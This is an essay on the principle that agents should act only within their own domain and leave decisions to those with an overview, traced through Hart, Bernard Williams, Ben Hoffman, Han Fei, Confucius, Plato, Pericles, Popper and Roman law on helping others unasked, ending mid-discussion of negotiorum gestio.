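# Acting only where one is responsible: a principle of influence, authority and accountability

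## What the principle says and what "responsible" means

Acting only where one is responsible is a principle about who may change what, and it combines two conditions. The responsibility condition is that an agent (a person, an organisation or anything else that acts) should affect only what it is responsible for. The overview condition is that decisions should rest with those who have a good picture of the whole. No classic text combines the two under one name, but one or the other appears in ancient Chinese and Greek writing on government, in the law on acting for other people and on helping them unasked, in the European Union's rule about which level of government should act, in the mathematical theory of collective choice, in the ethics of whistleblowing and, recently, in the rules that companies write for AI agents.

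The two conditions can conflict in ordinary situations, although they are easy to confuse because the person in charge of a well-run organisation is usually also the person with the overview. Suppose Dana is planning an office's summer outing and Marek keeps the leave calendar. Dana picks the second Friday in July, but only Marek knows that a third of the staff will be away that day. Under the responsibility condition, the date is Dana's to choose and Marek should not interfere. Under the overview condition, Marek should choose, or at least Dana should not choose alone. Marek's knowledge is also incomplete, since he doesn't know what the venue charges in August. The obvious solution is for Marek to tell Dana about the absences, but whether the responsibility condition allows even that depends on what "responsible" and "affect" mean, and neither word is simple to define.

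### Hart's sea captain

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the senses of "responsible" in a 1967 article that reappeared a year later in his book *Punishment and Responsibility* (John Gardner, *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, 2008). Hart began with an invented sea captain who, as captain, is responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He gets drunk every night of the voyage and is responsible for the loss of the ship. He maintains that the winter storms were responsible. Some suspect he is mad, but the doctors find him responsible for his actions, and the courts hold him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life and property.

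Hart drew four senses of "responsibility" from the captain's story. Role responsibility is the set of duties the captain takes on with his post. Causal responsibility belongs to whatever caused the wreck, whether a person or a storm. Liability responsibility is what the courts impose. Capacity responsibility is what the doctors were checking, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as having understanding, reasoning and self-control.

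Only one of these senses makes the responsibility condition a usable rule. In the causal sense, nobody could ever break it. Porter and colleagues count an actor as causally responsible for an outcome if what the actor did was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together sufficed for it, so whoever affects a thing is responsible for it. In the capacity sense, the rule lets every sane adult meddle in everything. In the liability sense, it gives the widest permissions to whoever can afford the damages. Courts also tend to settle liability after the event, whereas Marek needs to know beforehand what he may do.

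The role sense remains, so "responsibility" used alone means having the job of looking after something from now on. An agent's domain is everything it is responsible for. Responsibility is distinct from liability, which is having to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and from accountability, which is having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge and sanction it.

Accountability matters more here than Hart's list might suggest. Gardner, following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, complains that Hart and his American contemporary Joel Feinberg built their accounts too much around blame. Gardner thinks the ability to answer for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse, even a bad one, is more basic than blame. In the office, a domain is useful in large part because the staff know whom to ask if the outing falls on a terrible date. If Marek has quietly changed the date, they will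 ask Dana, and she will be unable to explain it.

A badly defined domain deserves less deference. Porter and colleagues propose that whoever assigns a role should state it clearly, fit it to the context, make sure the holder has the ability and support to carry it out, and keep it from conflicting with the holder's other duties. The requirement that the role be achievable indirectly includes the overview condition. For example, if an employer asks Dana to choose a date but doesn't let her see the calendar, she can do the job properly only by luck.

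### Three readings of the ban

Taken literally, a ban on affecting anything outside one's domain would rule out nearly every act. In *Universal Moral Core Principle 2*, a post on his blog Continuations, the investor Albert Wenger writes that when he orders a cappuccino at breakfast, he has a very dilute influence on the future of coffee growers, traders and roasters, and on cows and dairy farmers. An effect on people outside the decision-maker's domain is a spillover, and nobody can get through a morning without causing some. Dana's outing has spillovers on the caterer, on the traffic and on whoever has to collect the children that Friday.

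So the ban needs to be narrowed by specifying whether it prohibits having any effect at all, exercising deliberate control, or making the final decision.

Under the any-effect reading, Marek is not allowed to mention the absences, since Dana might change her mind. He is not allowed to stay at home on the day either, because that changes the numbers. Even keeping quiet might be a breach, because if his silence lets a bad date stand, it has affected the outing. He would then be in breach whatever he does. A defender could rule that omissions do not count, but Marek would then be permitted only to do nothing.

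The control reading forbids acting to determine the outcome of a matter in someone else's domain instead of leaving the decision to that person. Marek may show Dana the calendar and argue for a different Friday as warmly as he likes. He may not mention only the absences that favour the date he wants, or grant leave requests in July in order to make her date unworkable. Approving leave is part of his own job, so an agent can try to control another's domain while acting within its own. A rough test for telling argument from control is whether Dana still has the relevant facts and can refuse without consequences she couldn't reasonably bear. Many cases of hard bargaining will be close to the line.

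Under the final-decision reading, Marek is only forbidden to settle the date himself, for example by emailing the invitation or confirming with the venue. He may present facts selectively or organise a boycott. This reading protects only Dana's authority, meaning her right to make a decision that others must treat as settled.

Almost any act that violates the principle on the final-decision reading also violates it on the control reading. The exception is an honest mistake. If Marek sincerely believes the date was his to set, he has made a decision that was Dana's without trying to control her domain.

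The any-effect reading is unworkable as a rule for living agents. The final-decision reading is easier to check than the control reading, because an onlooker can ask who sent the email. But it allows cases where Dana may have a title and no actual choice, because Marek has arranged everything around her. The control reading covers this case, but applying it requires judging what Marek was trying to do.

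### Where a domain comes from

None of this helps unless there is some way to tell who is responsible for what. Three sources have a claim.

Office is the most familiar basis for responsibility. In *Role Responsibility*, Peter Cane (2016) argues, mainly with public institutions in view, that role responsibility rests on authority and power rather than on physical and mental capacity. If he is right, a minister is responsible for a department because of the post she holds, and her deputy gains no share of that responsibility by being cleverer. This fits the responsibility condition well but the overview condition rather badly.

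Responsibility can also come from consent or an undertaking. Dana may have volunteered for the outing, or the others may have asked her to take it on. People seem to be responsible for some matters without being appointed, such as what they read in bed. Amartya Sen brought this kind of private sphere into social choice theory.

Responsibility can also come from the ability to help, an idea that overlaps with Robert Goodin's view that responsibility follows from other people's vulnerability to what one does. Wenger holds a strong version of this idea. On Continuations, he proposes three principles as a universal moral core, and the second is to accept the responsibility that comes from power. He defines power as the ability to influence the future for others through one's choices and actions.

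When combined with Wenger's principle, the responsibility condition forbids no act that affects other people. Under the condition, an agent should affect only what it is responsible for. Under Wenger's principle, an agent that can affect the future of others is responsible for doing so. Since anyone who does affect others can affect them, every such act falls within the actor's domain. In practice, someone could also abuse this reasoning by seizing control of a thing and then citing that control as the basis of a duty to manage it.

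The circle depends on switching between two meanings of "responsible", and Wenger's own definition is enough to prevent this. By responsibility he means taking into account the impact of one's actions on those they affect, which is a duty of care. Marek has this duty whenever he does something that affects the outing, but it does not entitle him to choose the date. Power can create a duty of care without creating a domain. For example, a lorry driver owes cyclists attention because he has a great deal of power over them on the road, but he may not pick their routes. Wenger's third principle, to value the diversity and autonomy of different forms of consciousness, supports the same conclusion.

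It seems that the ability to help can sometimes create a domain. Where nobody holds the relevant office and the person at risk cannot ask for help, a bystander who can act may be the only candidate. But the circularity shows that ability is not enough by itself. Some further fact is also needed, such as the absence of anyone else with a better claim, and without it the condition would be empty.

In a follow-up post on Continuations, Wenger also objects to people who lighten their moral load by narrowing what "responsibility" covers. His example is Milton Friedman's 1970 essay on business, which rejected any responsibility of managers beyond making profits. Wenger thinks people who hold power may seek counsel or give some of it away, but may not disclaim the responsibility. None of the three readings of the responsibility condition prevents people from abusing it by saying "not my department."

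### Answering for what one fails to prevent

Some moral philosophers would reject the responsibility condition because they hold that an agent answers just as much for what it fails to prevent as for what it does. Their case is stronger than it may look to people who favor clearly defined roles. A person who loses a leg is just as injured whether a stranger did the damage or merely let it happen. Domains are often accidents of history or convenience, and it is hard to see why the injured should suffer for them. The argument from impartiality goes deeper. Most people accept that "it's me" is no moral reason for a benefit to go to one person rather than another. If so, it is unclear why it should matter morally whether I or someone else caused a harm.

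Bernard Williams set out that last argument before attacking the view it supports, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). He was criticizing consequentialism, which assesses actions by the states of affairs they lead to, and especially utilitarianism, which assesses those states by the happiness in them. If only states of affairs have ultimate value, he reasoned, it can make no difference whether an agent or someone else brings about a bad one. He called the result negative responsibility. On this view, an agent who knows that not doing X will lead to a worse outcome than doing X, and who voluntarily refrains from X, is responsible for the worse outcome.

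Two stories test this. George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that does chemical and biological warfare research, which George opposes. If George refuses, the post will go to a man who has no such scruples and will push the research faster. Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, wanders into a town square where soldiers are about to shoot twenty randomly chosen captives as a warning to protesters. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim, as his guest, shoots one himself. If Jim declines, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives and the other villagers are begging Jim to accept. As Williams understands utilitarianism, it implies that George should take the job and Jim should shoot, and that both answers are obvious.

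His criticism is that describing the result of Jim's refusal as twenty deaths leaves out that Pedro kills them. The killing counts as an outcome of the refusal as long as Pedro would not have done it had Jim agreed. That may be enough to make Jim responsible in some thin sense, but it does not justify saying that Jim made it happen. If the captain said that Jim had left him no alternative, the captain would be lying.

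Williams then asks what Pedro's plans are doing to Jim. A utilitarian agent must do whatever produces the best total, and other people's projects, vicious as well as decent, largely determine what that is. The agent's own deepest commitments count as one set of satisfactions among many. Williams thinks it absurd to ask a person to set aside a conviction he has built his life around merely because others have arranged things so that acting on it would produce a worse total. Such a demand cuts people off from their actions and the convictions behind them, and so attacks their integrity in the literal sense of being whole.

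Williams does not support the responsibility condition. He thought the utilitarian was wrong about George but probably right about Jim, and he could hardly imagine anyone thinking it adequate for Jim to reply that the whole thing was none of his business. He also called it bad faith to suppose that a person's roles could account for all of their responsibilities. He defends the view that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, which is compatible with doing a good deal outside one's job.

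The condition can still give tolerable answers in both stories if consent counts as a source of responsibility. The captain's invitation carries no weight because he had no right to dispose of the captives. But the captives' own pleas carry a lot, since their lives are at stake, and Jim would be acting in their domain at their request. Whether George takes a job is his own affair, but the older chemist wants him to take this one partly to keep the more zealous man out. If George meant to slow the research down, he would be taking the post to frustrate the work it exists to do. On the control reading, that is a reason to decline, regardless of his peace of mind.

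Consequentialists object that Jim's refusal looks like self-indulgent squeamishness. He keeps his hands clean while nineteen people who could have lived die, and his distaste matters very little by comparison. Williams concedes that this objection is powerful but replies that it begs the question. Jim's reluctance expresses his thought that the killing would be wrong, and he does not experience it as an unpleasant sensation to weigh against other sensations. The charge of squeamishness assumes a utilitarian view of his feelings and gives him no independent reason to adopt it. Williams's reply seems right, but it shows only that the charge does not settle the matter. The nineteen avoidable deaths remain an objection to refusing.

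A subtler consequentialist reply accepts the responsibility condition as a good rule of thumb, because people get better results when each looks after their own domain and leaves the others alone. Williams raised a difficulty for rules of thumb in general, using the example of gas bills. A company may let a small billing error through because stopping the process to fix it would cost more than the error. But once a clerk has stopped and spotted the mistake, the saving is lost and there is no reason to let the bill stand. Similarly, once Marek has looked into the matter and found that Dana's date is bad, the rule of thumb gives him no further reason to hold back.

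The gas-bill argument assumes that the clerk has read the bill correctly. Marek has seen one calendar, but not the venue's prices or Dana's reasons for rejecting August. Where interference goes wrong because people feel sure after seeing only part of the situation, feeling sure doesn't justify breaking the rule when one is tempted to. The overview condition therefore gives a consequentialist reason for the responsibility condition, but that reason doesn't apply if Marek has in fact seen everything, which is possible.

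### Does universal responsibility lead to universal control?

In *Against responsibility* (2017), Ben Hoffman takes the worry about confident interferers much further. The essay is about the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. Hoffman argues that people try to control whatever they take responsibility for, so someone who takes responsibility for everything will try to control everything. He thinks pursuing control does damage because it either sets people against other agents or leaves them paralysed, since they can't weigh every act's consequences for the universe.

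Hoffman illustrates the middle step with two donors. Alice gives to a society for curing rare diseases in cute puppies, and Bob gives to the Against Malaria Foundation. An outsider who could give one of them more money would choose Bob. Hoffman argues that the same reasoning applies if the outsider is Bob himself. Bob already denies that he has a private right to his own money when there are stronger claims on it, so he has no principled reason to respect Alice's right to hers. He will see other people's freedom to choose as an obstacle, or as a concession he makes so that they will tolerate him. He will want them to behave predictably, so he will tell them simplified stories instead of giving them information. His plan is to gain control first and then use it to do good. People with every sort of aim also want control, so Bob can expect to spend his life fighting them for it.

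The opening premise, a claim about psychology, is the weak one, since people often meet their responsibilities by handing things over or asking for help. Hoffman partly anticipates this when he notes that someone who finds a better candidate will put resources behind that candidate's bid for control. But negative responsibility does not logically require anyone to seek control. If seeking control destroys trust and wastes effort, an agent who answers for all consequences has to count those too. One commenter on the essay makes this point and adds that rule consequentialism, which judges acts by whether they follow rules that would have good results if generally adopted, has long dealt with such problems.

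Hoffman objects that if every person is responsible for everything that happens, the same outcome gets counted many times. This double-counting objection fails for blame, because two guards who both fall asleep can each be fully to blame for one escape. It works much better for credit, as when Hoffman mocks the Gates Foundation for claiming all of an improvement to which many others contributed. It also works for planning, since two people who each treat the whole outing as their responsibility will book two venues.

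The remaining claim is about how well-intentioned people with a partial view tend to behave when they believe everything is up to them. It is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Hoffman draws mostly on the people around him, says he is unsure, and exempts many effective altruists from the description. His one documentary example is the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose impact page counted money moved and website visits without measuring what donors would otherwise have done. His own footnote weakens this example by noting that GiveWell's fuller report did track this, and found that about a quarter of the donations it influenced would otherwise have gone to other charities working in poor countries.

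Hoffman suspects that a push towards having less effect on the world would do some good at present, but he does not think that people should minimise their effect. When people ask him where to donate, he is happy to talk, but he usually does no more than introduce them to others or coach them through ways of thinking about the decision. He plainly affects where the money goes, but he leaves the choice to the donors.

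## Offices that must not overlap: Han Feizi and Plato

In the *Han Feizi*, a Chinese book on government from the third century BCE, officials leave one another's work alone because the ruler will punish them if they interfere, whereas Hoffman leaves his friends' decisions to them because he thinks it best. The book is traditionally credited to Han Fei (d. 233 BCE), a member of the ruling house of the state of Hán who wrote mostly for kings. Some scholars doubt that he wrote all of it, but Goldin (2013) accepts most of it as genuine in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a scholarly companion to Han Fei.

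Chapter 7 of the Han Feizi has a story about Marquis Zhao, who ruled Hán from 362 to 333 BCE. The marquis got drunk and fell asleep, and the keeper of the hat saw that he was cold and laid a robe over him. The marquis woke up pleased and asked his attendants who had covered him. When they told him, he punished the keeper of the robe for neglecting his duty and the keeper of the hat for overstepping his office. Han Fei adds that the marquis disliked being cold but thought it more dangerous for officials to take on each other's work. Han Fei doesn't say how either man was punished. The lines after the story prescribe death for overstepping an office and only an unspecified punishment for failing to live up to one's words, so the keeper of the hat may have been punished more severely than the keeper of the robe.

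### Why punish a kindness?

Han Fei starts from the fact that a ruler cannot watch everyone. Pines (2013), in *Submerged by Absolute Power*, translates a passage from chapter 6 of the *Han Feizi* in which a ruler who inspects his hundred officials in person finds the day too short, and the officials make whatever he looks at appear better than it is. The ruler needs officials because the states of the time had grown too large for one man to run, but he can't trust them, since Han Fei assumes that they all serve themselves. He therefore needs a way to test them that requires little watching and no expertise.

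The test is *xingming*, which Goldin translates as "performance and title". A minister says what he will accomplish, and the ruler gives him the task on that basis. The ruler later compares the result with what the minister said, rewarding a match and punishing a mismatch. Goldin's example is a bridge that needs repair. If the ruler looked for the minister who knew most about bridges, every minister who wanted the post would pretend to be that man. Instead, he waits until someone offers to do the job at a certain cost by a certain date, so he needs to know very little about bridges himself. Ministers will promise a lot to win the task, but they will be wary of promising too much because they will have to answer for any shortfall.

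The comparison is informative only if one person produced each result. If the marquis had not asked who covered him, he would have credited his warmth to the keeper of the robe, who had done nothing. If two ministers patch the same bridge, the ruler can't tell whom to reward when it stands or punish when it falls. This argument is a reconstruction. Han Fei's own reason is that officials who keep to their offices and their words can't form cliques and act on each other's behalf. For example, a keeper of the hat who hides a colleague's lapse may later want the favour returned.

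Han Fei would also punish a minister who promises little and achieves a lot. He explains that the ruler has nothing against great achievements, but that the mismatch does more harm than the achievement does good. He doesn't say what the harm is. Presumably, if rulers rewarded ministers for exceeding their promises, every minister would promise less than he could do, and the ruler couldn't tell a cautious offer from a lazy one. Goldin points out that no contractor today expects a penalty for finishing under budget, and that a modern client usually specifies the job, whereas Han Fei lets the minister define it. The second difference may help explain the first, because a client who has described the work himself can recognise a bargain, while Han Fei's ruler can only judge the result against what the minister proposed.

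Han Fei also distrusted generosity because he thought any benefit that comes from a minister buys loyalty that ought to go to the ruler. Earlier in the chapter he tells of Tian Chang, a minister in the state of Qi, who obtained titles and stipends from his duke and passed them out to other ministers. Tian Chang also gave out grain in oversized measures, so the common people got more than their due. The duke lost control of rewards and was then assassinated. On this view, it was a bad sign that the marquis woke up pleased with the keeper of the hat.

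Another work, the *Guanzi*, goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy*, one of its chapters urges the ruler to execute ministers for unauthorised actions even when these succeed, and to pardon ministers who fail while strictly obeying orders. The encyclopedia defends this by comparison with an army, where keeping the chain of command intact matters more than having the best possible person at the top. The comparison has some force, because a captain who seizes a hill without orders may leave a gap in the line that he can't see, and his general's plans may have depended on his staying put. It fits the case of the marquis less well, because nobody's plans depended on his being cold.

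### What the marquis gains and what he loses

The rule lets the ruler trace any result, good or bad, to the official who must account for it. Bryan Van Norden, whose view Goldin summarises, thinks modern states need some of this. We would want the director of the FBI to do his assigned tasks and firmly refuse any others, because an intelligence chief who helped out wherever he saw a need would be frightening.

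In the story, though, the marquis learned exactly who had done what by asking one question, so he already had the accountability he wanted. He could have kept it while punishing the keeper of the robe and thanking the keeper of the hat. Williams's gas-bill argument applies here, because a rule designed for a ruler who doesn't know the facts seems to serve no purpose once he knows them. The best reply is that the punishment was meant for the other officials in the room. Some of them might help a colleague secretly or for payment, and they will remember that even a man who helped openly for nothing was punished.

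That reply depends on how many dangerous helpers there are. Han Fei thought that nearly every minister was one, and he warned that a minister who had not yet murdered his ruler just hadn't gathered enough allies. Pines finds this obsession odd because, by the count he cites, subordinates murdered only six rulers in the Warring States period (453–221 BCE), in which Han Fei lived, compared with well over fifty in the period before it. Pines allows that some plots may have failed without leaving a record, and it is also possible that murders were rare because rulers had learned to control their ministers. Still, if Han Fei exaggerated the danger, the marquis gained less than Han Fei thought by punishing the helper who covered him with a robe.

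Han Feizi's method has clear drawbacks. Once the marquis has punished his hat-keeper for covering him with a robe as he slept, everyone at court has reason not to help outside their own office, even if a lamp falls over while its keeper is away. The method also neglects problems that no minister has volunteered to solve. Goldin gives overfishing and global warming as modern examples, because self-interested ministers would not expect to profit from working on them. A stricter ban on overlapping offices would not help with problems that belong to no office.

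Han Fei reduced these drawbacks more than the story suggests. Chapter 43 of the *Han Feizi 韓非子* (Chinese text at Chinese Notes) discusses a maxim of Shen Buhai, who was chief minister to the same Marquis Zhao for fifteen years, according to the ancient biography *lao zi han fei lie zhuan* (Chinese Text Project). Shen Buhai taught that officials should not go beyond their offices and should not speak even about what they know. Han Fei accepts the first half as keeping to one's post but rejects the second because it stops people from reporting wrongdoing. He argues that a ruler sees best with the eyes of the whole state and hears best with its ears, and he asks what the ruler can rely on if people who know things keep quiet.

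So Han Fei rejects the any-effect reading of the responsibility condition, at least where the listener is the ruler. An official may change what happens by passing on information, but he breaks the rule if he does another official's job. The keeper of the hat could presumably have reported that the keeper of the robe was absent, but the ruler, who had the authority to act on the report, was drunk and asleep. Permission to speak doesn't help much if nobody is listening, or if the listener decides badly, as happened to the engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger.

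### Confucius on other people's offices

The ban on meddling is older than Han Fei. In *Analects* 8.14, Confucius (551–479 BCE) says that someone who does not hold an office should not plan its policies. Passage 14.26 repeats the saying and adds a remark by his disciple Zengzi that a gentleman's thoughts do not go beyond his position. *Legalism* (Eno, 2010) places the idea within Confucius's picture of government as a ceremony, which succeeds only if each participant performs his own part and nobody else's. According to Eno, Han Fei's tradition borrowed the idea and turned it into a coercive code.

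Taken at face value, the *Analects* version forbids more than Han Fei's. Han Fei punishes acts, whereas Confucius warns against planning and Zengzi against thinking. No ruler could detect a breach of Zengzi's rule, so its purpose can hardly be to help a ruler trace who did what. Neither saying in the *Analects* mentions a penalty. They describe how a decent person restrains himself, perhaps because someone outside an office rarely knows what its holder faces. If that is the reason, Confucius was drawing on something like the overview condition, but the sayings are too short to settle this.

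Confucius's own conduct suggests a milder rule. Book 14 also records his response when a minister in the neighbouring state of Qi murdered his duke. The murderer was Tian Chang, the man with the oversized grain measures, called Chen Heng in the *Analects*. Confucius bathed, went to court and asked the duke of Lu to send an army. The duke told him to ask the three families who held the real power, and when he did, they refused. Confucius said that, having once ranked just below the great officers, he had not dared to leave the matter unreported. He had certainly thought about a war that was not his to declare, but he took his proposal to the people who could declare it and dropped it when they refused, which is roughly what the control reading requires.

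### Plato on doing one's own work

Plato's *Republic*, written in Athens around 375 BCE, defines justice as doing one's own work and not meddling in what belongs to others (433a). Socrates and his companions imagine a city to find out what justice is. They divide its citizens into producers, soldiers and the guardians who rule. From the beginning, each person does the one job that suits his nature. In Book IV, after finding wisdom, courage and moderation in the city, Socrates proposes that justice is this principle they have been following all along.

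Socrates says the city suffers no great harm if a carpenter and a cobbler exchange tools, or if one man tries to do both jobs. But it ruins the city when someone suited to a trade, carried away by his wealth, supporters or strength, forces his way into the class of soldiers, or when an unworthy soldier forces his way into the class of rulers. Socrates calls meddling between the classes the greatest harm to the city and identifies it with injustice (434a–c).

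By Plato's standard the keeper of the hat did almost nothing wrong, since he briefly did the job of a man of about his own rank. Plato and Han Fei object to different kinds of overlap because they worry about different things. Han Fei wants to know who produced each result, so he objects to confusion between any two offices, even two in the wardrobe. Plato is afraid of incompetent people running the city, and a cobbler who does some carpentry doesn't create that danger.

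Plato's reason for reserving government to the guardians comes a few pages earlier, where Socrates asks what makes the city wise (428b–429a). The carpenters' knowledge would make the city good only at carpentry, and the same goes for the smiths and the farmers. Socrates looks for the knowledge needed to deliberate about the city as a whole and how it can best manage its affairs at home and with other cities (428c–d). The guardians, the smallest group in the city, have this knowledge, and the city as a whole is wise because of them.

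This is a strong form of the overview condition. Decisions about the whole belong to the people who understand it, even though they are few and everyone else is an expert in something. For Plato, understanding the whole means knowing what is good for all the parts together. The guardians don't know everything the producers know, so they would still need someone to tell them that the harvest had failed.

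The two conditions conflict in Dana's office, but Plato arranges his city so that they can't. Looking after the whole city is itself one of the jobs, and it goes to those who know how to do it, so an ignorant person who tries to rule fails both conditions. The arrangement fails, however, if the city picks the wrong people, because under the responsibility condition, anyone who knows better must still keep out.

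### Pericles and the useless citizen

The best-known reply to this way of thinking is a speech older than the *Republic*, which the Athenian leader Pericles gave in the winter of 431–430 BCE over the first dead of the war with Sparta. In the historian Thucydides' version (2.40), Pericles says that the Athenians are unusual in calling a man who takes no part in public affairs useless, where others might say that he minds his own business. He adds that people who are busy with their own trades still understand politics adequately, and that debate doesn't hinder action, but failing to be informed by debate before acting does.

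Pericles can accept the responsibility condition and still disagree with Plato about domains. If the city belongs to all its citizens, a cobbler who votes on the war is doing his own work and would be neglecting it if he stayed at home. Athens excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners from that work. Pericles disagrees with Plato more deeply about knowledge, because he thinks ordinary citizens can judge policies well enough, even if few of them could draw one up. If he is right, a debate among people who each have only part of the overview can produce the whole, which Plato looks for in a small class.

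Plato had reasons to doubt this. He grew up during the same war, which Athens lost after its assembly had voted for a disastrous expedition to Sicily. An Athenian jury later condemned Socrates to death. These cases show that a large body of citizens can decide terribly, but no city has tried Plato's guardians, so we don't know whether they would do better.

### Popper's charge

Karl Popper attacked Plato's definition of justice in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that Plato uses "just" to mean whatever serves the best state, and that Plato thought the state was best served by stopping all change, by keeping the classes rigidly apart and one of them in power. Popper thought that most people, in Plato's time as in his own, connected justice with equal treatment under the law, and that Plato used the admired word for class rule instead.

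Popper was especially scornful of one of Plato's arguments. Socrates observes that judges try to ensure that nobody takes what belongs to others or loses what is his own, and he concludes that justice is having and doing one's own (433e–434a). Popper replied that a thief could likewise argue that his plan to take your money is his own, so he acts justly when he carries it out. The joke points to a real gap in the argument. A person's property and station in life are "one's own" in different senses, so returning a cobbler's stolen coat to him does not show that he should remain a cobbler.

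Plato's defenders can answer part of the charge. Socrates checks the definition against ordinary opinion, arguing that a person whose soul is in order, with each part doing its own work, would be the last to embezzle a deposit, rob a temple or betray a friend (442e–443a). Plato's classes are also not simply hereditary. The rulers must demote their own unfit children and promote gifted children of farmers and craftsmen (415b–c). In Book V, women can become guardians too. The guardians get few of the usual rewards of a ruling class, since they may own no land or gold and have no private houses (416d–417b). When one of Socrates' companions complains that they will not be very happy, Socrates answers that the aim is the happiness of the whole city rather than of any one class.

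This is a fairly good answer to the suggestion that Plato gave a noble name to a class's greed. It doesn't help a farmer who thinks the guardians have misjudged his daughter, because they decide who is fit to rule and she cannot appeal. Socrates also wants the citizens to believe a myth in which a god mixed gold, silver, iron or bronze into each of them at birth, which makes the guardians' decisions harder for them to question.

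### Who assigns the offices?

In Han Fei's system, ministers put themselves forward and the ruler confirms them. The ruler inherits his own position, and nobody may call him to account for how he rules. Han Fei condemned even revered dynastic founders who had overthrown tyrants, because they were ministers who had killed their rulers. According to chapter 5 of the *Han Feizi*, the ruler gets the credit when a policy succeeds, and the minister is held responsible when it fails.

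The test of performance and title therefore never applies to the marquis, even though he held the title of ruler and passed out that evening. Mencius, a follower of Confucius, was willing to apply the test to rulers. Eno recounts that someone asked Mencius whether King Wu had committed regicide by killing the tyrant Zhòu. Mencius answered that he had heard of the death of a solitary man called Zhòu but never of a king by that name, meaning that Zhòu had lost the title through his own conduct. Eno explains that Han Fei's tradition could not tolerate this view, because it lets individuals judge whether their ruler deserves the title.

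Han Fei expected most rulers to be mediocre, and he advised them to follow fixed laws, hide their preferences and stay out of daily business. Pines concludes that Han Fei wanted a ruler who was all-powerful as an institution but practically absent as a person. But Han Fei names nobody who could make a ruler follow the laws, and he doesn't explain who, besides the ministers themselves, would give the ruler honest reports about them. In a few chapters he turns to a small group of loyal experts, much like himself, but leaves unclear how they escaped the selfishness he finds in everyone else.

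In the *Republic*, the founders of the city select the first guardians by watching them from childhood and testing whether fear, pleasure or deception can shake their loyalty to the city. Later guardians educate and choose their own successors. Plato relies on this training and a ban on private property to keep the guardians honest. No outsider can remove them. In Book III, Socrates forbids guardians to get drunk because a guardian should know where he is, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guardian (403e). Popper thought Plato had misled political philosophy by asking who should rule. He wanted to ask instead how institutions can keep bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage.

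Athenian officials faced an audit at the end of their terms, though the Athenians didn't always hold them to account wisely. In 430 BCE, angry about the war and the plague, the citizens fined Pericles, then elected him general again soon afterwards (Thucydides 2.65). Plato came to favour a similar check in old age. In the *Laws*, his last work, the main speaker says that no human being can hold unchecked power over everything without becoming arrogant and unjust. He gives his new city a board of auditors to examine its officials, and he allows anyone to prosecute an auditor who behaves badly.

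## Helping without being asked: the neighbour's roof

Roman law also had a rule against meddling, but it made an exception that might have helped the keeper of the hat. The jurist Pomponius stated the rule in one line in the second century CE. Ballentine's Law Dictionary (1916), under *Culpa est immiscere se rei ad se non pertinenti*, translates it as "It is a fault to intermeddle in anything which does not concern one." The line survives in the *Digest* (50.17.36), the collection of earlier jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. *Culpa* was the Roman lawyers' ordinary word for fault that makes a person liable for damage, so Pomponius may have meant that a meddler has to pay when something goes wrong, however careful he was, rather than that all meddling is wicked.

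The exception is *negotiorum gestio*, managing another person's affairs without a mandate. (Exceeding a mandate is a separate problem.) Suppose Ines is walking in the mountains when a gale loosens the tiles on her roof. A storm due that night will soak the upper floor unless someone acts. Her neighbour Tomas phones her, gets no answer, and pays a roofer 800 to repair the roof. Does Ines owe him the 800, or should he have left the roof alone?

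### What counts as useful help

The praetor, the magistrate who ran Rome's civil courts, promised a legal action to anyone who had looked after an absent person's business. According to the jurist Ulpian, absent people would otherwise lose property because nobody was there to defend it. Jansen (2012), in *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)*, traces the practice to social duties among close associates and between masters and their clients. These duties were not legally binding, but people who acted on them could sue for their expenses.

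Tomas's case qualifies only if the roof is his neighbour's affair and he is looking after it for her without her having asked. Lorenz's (1999) outline of the modern German version, *Geschäftsführung ohne Auftrag (GoA)*, counts an affair as another's if it belongs to that person's sphere of interest or duty, which is nearly what "domain" means here. Tomas must also not have meant the repair as a gift. The jurist Modestinus, for example, refused an action to a man who had brought up his niece out of affection for his sister.

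The help must also have been useful, and Ulpian judged this by how things stood when the work began (*Digest* 3.5.9.1). Someone who had sensibly repaired a house or treated a sick slave could recover his costs even if the house then burned down or the slave died. So if lightning destroys Ines's house a week later, she still owes Tomas 800. She would have lost the same money if she had been at home and hired the roofer herself.

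In the same passage Ulpian reports an argument about a house that its owner had abandoned as not worth repairing. The jurist Labeo had allowed the helper's claim in general terms, and Proculus objected that this would make an owner pay for repairs to a house he had given up. Celsus ridiculed Labeo's view, arguing that a person who adds something unnecessary, or burdens the owner with it, hasn't managed the owner's affairs properly. Ulpian agreed and would refuse the claim even if the helper honestly thought the work was useful.

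The owner therefore bears the risk of later bad luck, and the helper bears the risk of misjudging what the owner needs. This division seems sensible because Tomas can often reduce his risk by asking Ines's sister about Ines's plans, whereas neither he nor Ines can do much about lightning. It also discourages ambitious helpers. Modestinus considered a case in which two brothers jointly owned some unproductive land. The elder put up large buildings on it and wanted the younger to share the cost, but Modestinus rejected the claim because the buildings were unnecessary and the elder had built them for pleasure.

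### Duties without matching rights

Ines can hold Tomas to account whether or not he was right to step in. He must take care, tell her what he did, explain what he spent and hand over anything he gained. Jansen finds that the institution at first concerned only the claims of the absent person, here Ines, and that the helper's claim for expenses came later.

The Roman jurists varied the standard of care with the kind of help. Pomponius held that a person who managed an absent man's business without his knowledge was liable for negligence as well as fraud. Labeo thought that a friend who stepped in out of affection, to stop a forced sale, should sometimes be liable only for fraud. Proculus held a helper liable even for accidental losses if he started a kind of business that the absent man never did, such as buying new slaves. The absent man kept any profits after setting them off against the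 losses.

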